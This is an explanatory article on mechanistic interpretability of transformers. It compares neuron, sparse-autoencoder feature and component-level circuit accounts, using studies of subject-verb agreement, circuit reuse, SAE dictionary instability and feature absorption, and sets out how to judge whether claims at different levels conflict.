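# Keeping explanations of a neural network coherent across neurons, features and circuits

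## Neurons, features and circuits as levels of description

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's activations (the numbers that pass through it) and the learned weights that produce them, and try to work out which parts cause a given behaviour. They can describe the network by its individual neurons, by features, which are directions in the space of activations that each seem to carry one meaning, or by circuits, which are small sets of interacting parts. A *level* of description is a choice of units, and levels differ in how fine their units are. Two people can study the same behaviour in the same network at different levels and reach different accounts, and it is often unclear whether either is mistaken.

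### The running sum inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. A *component* is one whole attention head or MLP block.

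No component overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds that output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the resulting total, the *residual stream*, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. After layer $L$ it equals

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r} A_{k,r} + M_k\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, $A_{k,r}$ is what head $r$ of layer $k$ added, and $M_k$ is what that layer's MLP block added. It may not be obvious that heads add, since the usual presentation stacks their results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. But one can cut that matrix into a slab per head. Multiplying each head's result by its own slab and adding up the products gives exactly the same answer.

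The network's score for each possible next token, its *logit*, is a linear function of the final residual stream, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a fixed input, this rescaling only reweights the components' contributions. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit therefore splits into one direct share per component, plus a share for $h_0$ and any constant terms. These shares do not measure the effect of removing a component, because later components take its output as part of their input and would change too.

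### Neurons and superposition

The MLP block computes

$$M = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, typically to about four times its width. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately, and $W_2$ returns the result to the original width. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. A *neuron* is one of the numbers that $\sigma$ outputs. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_2$, the formula becomes $M = \sum_i a_i w_i + b_2$. The output of an MLP block is therefore the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant, so here the description by neurons fits exactly inside the description by blocks.

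Because $\sigma$ treats each coordinate separately, the neuron axes matter to the computation. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, since rotating it along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Papers define "neuron" differently, so two "neuron-level" results may concern different objects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) counts any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for using the coordinates just after the nonlinearity.

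Some neurons roughly stand for one thing, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

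A small example shows how that can work. Suppose two coordinates represent three features, whose directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is $(1, 0)$. Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the second and third features are present together, each at strength 1, the vector is $(-1, 0)$ and each of them reads as 0.5, half its true strength. The scheme works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, because they then rarely interfere with each other. The first coordinate takes part in all three features, and two of the features use both coordinates.

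Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. The 2022 team expected superposition to carry over from their toy networks, but were much less sure that the geometry they found would. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove superposition, though it is reason enough to look for better units.

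### Features and the sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding such units is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, much simpler model that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Given an activation vector $x$ from one place in the network, it produces

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x)\,d_j + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, a vector of length 1 that stays the same for every input. The number $f_j(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present in this input, and is zero for most features on most inputs. The vector $b$ is a constant offset, $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the other terms don't reproduce. Training reduces the error while penalising the total size of the $f_j$, which keeps the sum sparse. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features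 as $x$ had dimensions.

The equation is exact only because $\varepsilon(x)$ includes whatever the features miss. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in $x$, and deleting the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The error can therefore contain information the network needs without being an interpretable feature, and a feature-level account that omits it has a gap whose contents are unknown.

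Looking at one coordinate of the equation shows how features and neurons relate. When the SAE works on MLP activations, the activation of neuron $i$ is

$$x_i = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_{j,i} + b_i + \varepsilon_i(x)$$

where $d_{j,i}$ is entry $i$ of direction $d_j$. Many features can feed into one neuron, and one feature usually has sizeable entries at many neurons, a two-way mixing that *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) treats as the definition of superposition. One can sort neurons into MLP blocks with nothing left over or counted twice. There is in general no such sorting of neurons into features.

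The dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns is not unique. A larger SAE often splits one feature of a smaller SAE into several. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a "bank" feature that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. They also report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features recur. Each dictionary therefore gives its own feature-level description, and any claim about features is relative to the dictionary used.

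### Ablation and attribution

Researchers use *ablation* to measure how much a unit of any kind matters to an output. They replace the unit's activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's average over a dataset, and measure the change in the output. The choice of value matters because zero may put the network in a state that it never reaches on real text. Removing enough of any network will also damage it, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each ablation with the ablation of a random set of units of the same number and type. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that even a well-controlled result supports only a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, and does not show that the behaviour is located in those units and no others.

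*Attribution* estimates such effects by calculation, and gives every unit a *contribution*, a number for how much of the output it gets credit for. Suppose $m$ is the quantity of interest, for example the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and a unit's activation would go from $a$ to $a'$ if the input changed. The simplest method estimates the effect of that change as

$$\text{contribution} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

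This formula scores every unit at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas testing units by intervention takes a separate run of the network for each one. But it assumes that $m$ responds linearly to changes in activation. Marks and colleagues found its estimates accurate for most of their features but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations, a method known as *integrated gradients*. Different attribution methods can give the same unit different contributions, which matters when adding contributions together or comparing them across levels.

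### Circuits and their two tests

A *circuit* is a small subgraph of the network, made up of units and the connections between them, that is supposed to produce one behaviour. In a well-known early example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) uses a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups to explain how the language model GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

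Two tests have become standard. Let $m(M)$ be the average value of the metric for the full network $M$, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when every unit has been ablated. Let $m(C)$ be its value when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit $C$, and $m(M \setminus C)$ its value when the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest alone. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

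Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own, and a perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed from the network so, despite the name, a perfect circuit scores 0. For example, if the metric is 4 for the full network, 0 with everything ablated, 3 for the circuit alone and 1 for the network without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75 and completeness is 0.25.

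A circuit can be faithful, meaning it reproduces the model's behavior on its own, without being necessary for that behavior. Suppose two attention heads carry the same information and either would be enough. A circuit that includes only one of them can be fully faithful, yet ablating it changes little because the other head still supplies the information.

The definition of a circuit does not fix the size of its units. Li and Subramani defined circuits over attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model), and then over single neurons (229,376 to 350,208 in the same models). They also tried SAE features in one model, and the conclusions they could draw about a task changed with the unit. So "circuit level" refers to a way of organising units as well as a scale, and neurons, features and circuits are not simply ordered from finest to coarsest. For example, a circuit of features can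 be a finer description than a single attention head. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that even coarse units such as attention heads are polysemantic, and argue that networks do not naturally divide into heads, neurons or layers.

### One behaviour at several levels

Subject-verb agreement is a good test case because researchers have described it with nearly every kind of unit. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, chooses the verb form. They measured the gap between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs, and how much that gap shrank when they replaced activations with their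 averages.

At the level of components, the main component is one attention head in layer 13, which carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Ablating that head removes 67% of the gap. At the level of neurons, ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and feed the head, and eight neurons at the verb position, in the last two layers, act on its output. Some of those eight push towards the correct verb and others push against it. Ablating the head and all 18 neurons together removes 78% of the gap. Yao and colleagues could also describe the head's role more finely, as a single direction in its 256-dimensional value output.

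SAE features describe agreement in more recognisable terms, though the example here comes from a much smaller model. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", and found features that detect the subject's number, features that detect where the intervening phrase begins or ends, and features that promote singular or plural verb forms. They set a high threshold to keep the annotated circuit readable, which left it with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect scores on both tests with about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

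Differences between those three models don't need to be reconciled, since different networks may solve the task differently. But the accounts of pythia-1b all concern one behaviour in one network, so anyone who accepts the head, the 18 neurons and the single direction has to ask whether these descriptions must fit together, and in what sense.

Coherence could mean *additive coherence*, where the contributions of small units sum to the contribution of the group they make up. This very nearly holds inside the head. Ablating the single direction removes 70.9% of the gap and ablating the other 255 dimensions widens it by 4.5%, which sums to a 66.4% reduction, against 67% for the whole head. The contributions of the head and the neurons can't simply be added in this way. Ten of the neurons act by feeding the head, so their effect is already part of its 67%, and subtracting 67 from 78 to get 11%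 would not correctly measure the neurons' contribution.

The other sense is *causal coherence*, which means that intervening on the network and then translating the result to the coarser level gives the same result as translating first and then intervening at that level. For subject-verb agreement, the coarser description could be a rule with one variable, the number of the subject. If the two descriptions are causally coherent, setting the 18 neurons to their values for a plural noun should change the model's choice of verb in the same way that setting the variable to "plural" changes the verb in the rule.

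## Measured disagreements between levels

The accounts of subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b fit together reasonably well, but they cover one behaviour and come from one team. The fit gets worse across more tasks and models. Li and Subramani built two sets of circuits for the same tasks in the same models, one from components and one from single MLP neurons, and the two sets have nearly opposite properties.

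### The same tasks at two levels

The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a short passage (CopyColors), and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. The five models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

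Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples of each task and paired each with an altered prompt that has a different answer. They estimated every unit's contribution with a form of integrated gradients and kept the top 10% of units as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The circuit for a whole task $A$, written $C^A$, consists of the units that appear in at least half of the per-example circuits. *Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

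$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|C^A \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

High reuse means that mostly the same units matter whichever example the model gets.

The other two measures use ablation on 200 held-out examples. Let $\text{acc}_A(X)$ be the model's accuracy on task $A$ after the researcher sets the units in $X$ to zero, and let $R$ be the matched random set, drawn from outside the circuit. Then

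$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_A(R) - \text{acc}_A(C^A)}{\text{acc}_A(\varnothing)}$$

The *specificity gap* compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the circuits of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B = \text{acc}_A(\varnothing) - \text{acc}_A(C^B)$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit goes, then

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

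Suppose a model scores 90% on addition. Its score falls to 75% after a random ablation, to 30% when the addition circuit is removed, and to 35% on average when another task's circuit is removed. Necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5, so the circuit matters. But removing the addition circuit lowers the score by 60 points, only 5 more than removing another task's circuit does on average, so nearly all of the damage would have happened with the wrong circuit too.

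Component circuits stayed largely the same from example to example, with a median reuse of 88.6%, but their average specificity gap was only 0.7 points, so we can learn little about the task from them. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, with an average gap of 29.4 points, but their median reuse was 3.9%, so they cover very little of what happens on any one example. Average necessity was similar, at 0.56 for component circuits and 0.49 for neuron circuits.

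The contrast between neurons and components does not depend much on the settings. Neuron reuse was effectively zero when a neuron had to appear in 85% of examples to count as reused, while component reuse still averaged 38.5% when a component had to appear in every example. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros widened the neuron gap to 36.1 points and left the component gap at 1.6. A second attribution method gave the same overall pattern.

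### Why component circuits look alike

Much of the component result comes from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of them among its 234 components, and its per-example circuits of 24 components contained 20 to 24 MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. In the other models, the average per-example circuit also included at least 60% of the MLP blocks. Ablating any task's component circuit therefore removes most of the model's MLP computation, so damage to unrelated tasks is unsurprising. But even when Li and Subramani kept only the top 5% of components, ablating most component circuits damaged other tasks about as much as their own, so the overlap is not only due to taking too many components.

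Another experiment removed only the components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this hurt performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components took away 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap could be real and useful, because training may produce general-purpose parts that many behaviours share. The shared core would then deserve study in its own right. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Two of the heads do look general-purpose. One sends most of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text, whatever the task. The other attends to whichever tokens the task depends on, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and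 47% on the names in IOI.

The case is weaker for the MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani did not analyse individually. A block in Gemma 2 2B contains about 9,200 neurons, so two tasks can share the block without sharing a computation inside it. The neuron circuits suggest that this happens, since no pair of tasks shared more than 19% of the neurons in their combined circuits, apart from the two ARC sets, which resemble each other. However, the attribution method can miss important neurons. It scores a unit by how its activation changes between the original and altered prompts, so a neuron with the same activation on both gets a score of zero even if the task depends on it.

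### The exceptions, and a check with features

Two tasks do not fit the pattern. One is Boolean logic, where circuits had low necessity at both levels. The models scored only 57% to 88% on this task, and guessing gets about half, so ablation had little accuracy to remove.

Every model solved IOI perfectly. The component circuits were necessary on average, but ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The neuron result alone would suggest that the circuit has nothing to do with the task.

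Li and Subramani's follow-up with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features offers a possible explanation. They repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B using public SAEs for each of its 26 layers, keeping the SAEs' error terms fixed so that only ablations changed the model's outputs. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features instead lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by more than 100,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next. A circuit built only from features that recur across examples will therefore miss the ones that pick out the name.

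Features otherwise behaved much like neurons:

| Gemma-2-2B | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Average task circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |
| Reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Most of the difference in reuse between neurons and features comes from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Larger dictionaries, with about 65,000 features per layer, gave similar results on the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked. So features did not provide a middle level that is both stable across examples and specific to a task, at least in this model.

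Feature circuits achieved about the same necessity as neuron circuits with a tenth as many units, partly because the units were counted differently. The top 10% of neurons was taken from all neurons, which gave about 24,000 per example. The top 10% of features was taken only from features with a nonzero score, which gave roughly 1,100 to 3,100.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

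Researchers turned to features largely because they expected neuron circuits to be too large and tangled to be useful. Arora and colleagues challenged that expectation by finding a circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars". They found each circuit using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, and tested it on 40 more. Each circuit consisted of the neurons with the highest average contributions. To test it, they replaced the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with that neuron's average.

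They took neurons just after the nonlinearity, whereas earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together. Circuits over those output coordinates needed about 100 times as many units. Some of the evidence that features outperform neurons therefore came from a poor choice of which activations to treat as neurons.

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the feature circuits. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to *relevance patching* (RelP), which keeps the forward pass unchanged but calculates gradients differently in the backward pass. It treats the attention weights, the normalisation scale and the gating factor inside the nonlinearity as constants, and it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations together. For a given input, the network then behaves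 like a linear system, and the total contribution stays the same from layer to layer. The formula for a neuron's contribution is otherwise the same. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

The features in this comparison came from a public set of SAEs with dictionaries eight times as wide as the activations, and a different dictionary might do better. Still, the result shows that neurons can match a good existing set of features, which undermines the claim that sparse circuits require features.

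Arora and colleagues also asked whether a neuron circuit can be readable. An earlier study of a different model had used learned features to trace how it answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups that match those in the earlier study, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is some evidence that the levels can agree, but hand-picking 23 of the 257 neurons makes agreement easier to find, and the other 234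 also contribute to the answer.

### How far the two studies conflict

One study's finding of compact, reliable neuron circuits is mostly compatible with the other's finding of low neuron reuse across examples, once we account for the number of neurons involved. Li and Subramani's top 10% contains about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons per example. Low reuse means that most of these neurons change between examples, but a few hundred could still recur. Even when they kept only the top 1% in Gemma 2 2B, or about 2,400 neurons, between 37 and 763 neurons appeared in at least half of a task's examples. The lowest counts were for the ARC questions, which vary widely in content. Agreement sentences built from a fixed template are highly uniform, so we should expect them to share a small, stable set of neurons.

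The two studies also tested different properties. Reuse, necessity and the specificity gap do not show whether a circuit is faithful. Ablating a circuit that scores perfectly on faithfulness and completeness could still damage arithmetic or question answering, so the results for agreement don't show whether those 200 neurons are specific to agreement.

Both sets of neuron circuits also leave out attention heads, which keep working normally throughout the test. A neuron circuit can therefore have nearly perfect faithfulness even if an attention head is essential to the behaviour. In pythia-1b, a single attention head accounted for most of the agreement behaviour.

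The remaining disagreement is about whether feature circuits are smaller than neuron circuits. Li and Subramani found feature circuits a tenth the size of neuron circuits, while Arora and colleagues found no advantage in size. The two studies used different models, tasks, dictionaries and rules for choosing units, so neither result refutes the other. Both groups agree that switching from neurons to features did not greatly improve how well a circuit accounts for behaviour.

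### Dictionaries of different sizes

Two feature-level accounts can also conflict, even when they describe the same layer of the same network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). If SAEs did, conflicting accounts could be checked against a correct dictionary.

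One study compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. It measured the cosine similarity between feature directions, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they contain information that it had missed.

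The remaining features in the larger dictionary mostly repeat information that the smaller one already has. Some come from *feature splitting*, and others combine several earlier features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, for example, a small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The penalty on activity favours the nine, although they add no information.

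To test whether features in large dictionaries are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 "meta-features", about four of which were active for each original feature, and it explained 55% of the variance in those directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that many features are not atomic, but the meta-features may not be atomic either, and they leave nearly half of the variance unexplained.

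They advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. So "the model has an Einstein feature" and "the model combines a scientist feature with a Germany feature" can both fairly describe the same activations.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

An SAE's dictionary also depends on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the weights that detect each feature and once using its output direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The SAEs shared 42% of about 33,000 features in Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of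 their features.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different initializations, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, whose explanation predicted its activity well. Its closest available match in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages.

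Later results are less bleak. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Their dictionaries were smaller, with about 16,000 features, and they compared only the output directions, which is a more lenient test. Most features reappeared almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing some stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable features being active less often.

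They also found that the unstable features, though different in each SAE, span similar regions of activation space. Two people can similarly describe positions on the same map with different pairs of axes. If this is what happens in SAEs, we should compare groups of features rather than look for one-to-one matches. However, by one measure of effective dimension, the shared region covers about 60% of the available dimensions, so two SAEs could share it and still differ in ways that matter to a particular explanation.

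*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features when the SAE is suitably designed. This does not contradict the figure of 30%, which is the share of features above a threshold and so is not comparable with an average correlation.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can both reconstruct a model's activations well and still learn different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference on reconstruction, but only 2% of its features were a strict match. With 50 million tokens, the figure was 29%. An SAE's low reconstruction error therefore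 doesn't show that another good SAE would support the same explanation.

### When one feature absorbs another

Feature splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. Together, the two features still identify the words that a single "starts with L" feature would.

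*Absorption* is worse because a specific feature replaces a more general one on some tokens, and these exceptions are easy to overlook. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S" and is active on most tokens that do, but not on "short". Feature 1085 is active on that word instead. The "starts with S" component of its direction is only about a fifth as large as that of feature 6510, but feature 1085 is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues ablated feature 1085, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

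The reason lies in the way SAEs learn. Let $p$ be the direction for a general property, such as "starts with S", and $c$ the direction for a specific one that never occurs without it, such as the word "short". Suppose that both have length 1 and that they are at right angles. When both properties are present, the activation vector is $p + c$. An SAE can write this as

$$p + c = (1-\delta)\,p + 1\cdot(c + \delta p)$$

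for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The general feature has strength $1-\delta$, and the specific feature has strength 1 and a direction that includes some of $p$. Reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$, but the total strength is $2 - \delta$. Since training penalises total strength, it pushes $\delta$ towards 1, where the general feature is silent. Rescaling the specific feature's direction to length 1 changes its strength to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, but the total still falls, from 2 to about 1.41.

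The same equation matters for additive coherence because the two contributions add up to the right vector for every value of $\delta$, but changing $\delta$ moves the credit for $p$ from one feature to the other. A check of the sum would therefore always pass, and could not show which feature carries the information that "short" starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. The tests all concern spelling, where it is easy to know which tokens should activate a feature. For a property such as deception, nobody has a reliable list of the cases where the feature should activate, so missing activations would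 be much harder to notice.

### Forms of conflict

These cases involve a few forms of conflict, and a pair of explanations can show several at once:

- The explanations use different units. An Einstein feature in one dictionary may correspond to several features in another, or to none, so we need a way to translate between them before we can say that they contradict each other.
- They give different verdicts on importance. For IOI, ablating the component circuits lowers accuracy on average but ablating the neuron circuits does not, and a "starts with S" feature that matters for most S words does not matter for "short".
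- They differ in scope. One explanation may cover a fixed sentence template with the attention heads left alone, while another covers varied questions and includes the heads. Both can be right about the cases they cover.

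## Deciding whether two claims have to agree

Arora and colleagues found evidence for two seemingly contradictory claims about subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. One is that neuron circuits are much larger than feature circuits, and the other is that they are about as small. The difference came from changing what counted as a neuron and how neurons were scored. One-sentence claims like these leave out most of what a reader needs to tell whether they conflict, so the first step in comparing two explanations is to write each one out in full.

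### Writing out a claim

Seven entries cover most of what matters:

- Units: what counts as one unit, where in the network it sits, and whether the same unit at two token positions counts once or twice.
- Behaviour and metric: what the model does, and the number that measures it.
- Input distribution: the prompts that the claim covers.
- Baseline or replacement value: what an ablated activation becomes, which may be zero, an average over some set of prompts, or its value on another prompt.
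- Intervention: which units or connections the researcher changes, and whether these are the circuit or everything outside it.
- Quantity reported: the exact formula, including the order of averaging and the method for ranking units.
- Uncertainty: how much the number moves when the researcher resamples the prompts or switches to another reasonable method.

Several of these entries come from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). The paper lists six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the network, whether to replace whole units or single connections, what replacement value to use, which token positions to change, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to act on the circuit or on the rest of the network. It also compares seven well-known studies, no two of which made all the same choices.

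The two claims about agreement circuits look like this when written out:

| | "Neuron circuits are much larger" | "Neuron circuits are about as small" |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Coordinates of the MLP block's output, counted separately at each token position | Coordinates just after the nonlinearity, counted the same way |
| Behaviour and metric | Choice of verb form; logit of the right form minus logit of the wrong one | Same |
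| Input distribution | Four sentence templates, with 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it | Same |
| Replacement value | The unit's average over a dataset | Same |
| Intervention | Replace every unit of this type outside the circuit | Same |
| Quantity reported | Units needed for high faithfulness and low completeness, ranked by integrated gradients: about 100 times as many as for coordinates after the nonlinearity | The same count, ranked by RelP: about 200 |
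| Uncertainty | Average over four templates | Average over four templates, with supporting results from two Gemma 2 models |

The columns list different units and ranking methods, so both claims can be true. A simple count of units can also make a feature circuit look more compact than it is. Arora and colleagues included an SAE's error term in a feature circuit whenever its score was high enough, and counted it as one unit however much it contained.

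### Three kinds of conflict

Once both claims are written out, a researcher can change the entries of one to match the other's and run the experiment again. If the claims still imply different results, at least one of them is wrong. If the disagreement disappears, the original numbers may have measured the same thing in different ways, in which case one needs converting, or they may have measured different things, in which case both can stay as they are.

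In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined two conflicting claims about how language models copy words. They gave five Pythia models a task in which the model is given five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each word is in the training data, and searched for a circuit separately in each band and in a mixed control. The circuits contained partly different connections, which suggests that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. The rival claim is that the models use one mechanism and each search found a different part of it.

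The two claims predict different results for one experiment. Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in every condition, added those that appeared for one band only, and measured the gain in accuracy. If the mechanisms were separate, most of the gain should have been on that band. The other conditions gained 81% as much in the smallest model and 97% as much in the largest, which is strong evidence against separate mechanisms. The tests can detect a difference, since they did so in small transformers that had learned two rules. They did not cover token positions or features inside a component, so a narrower claim about specialisation could still be true at those levels.

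Disagreements that come from measuring different quantities are easier to resolve, but they can look just as serious. Suppose the right answer beats the wrong one by 4 logits on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and by 2 on both in the circuit alone. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. From the same results, one researcher could report that the circuit recovers too little of the behaviour and another that it recovers too much. Miller and colleagues found this effect in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, where averaging the percentages gave much higher scores than the original method. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, so converting between them requires the results for each prompt.

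A circuit's accuracy can also depend on whether the test keeps only the connections the search selected or all outgoing connections of every component with at least one selected connection. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the additional connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A comparison between a circuit of connections and a circuit of components should therefore score both the same way.

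Miller and colleagues give an unusually clear example of claims that answer different questions. They studied a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a program, so the correct algorithm is known. At each position, the program outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing its activation with the value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit by that test, but it does count if the test is to replace the activation with zero, because that destroys the position information.

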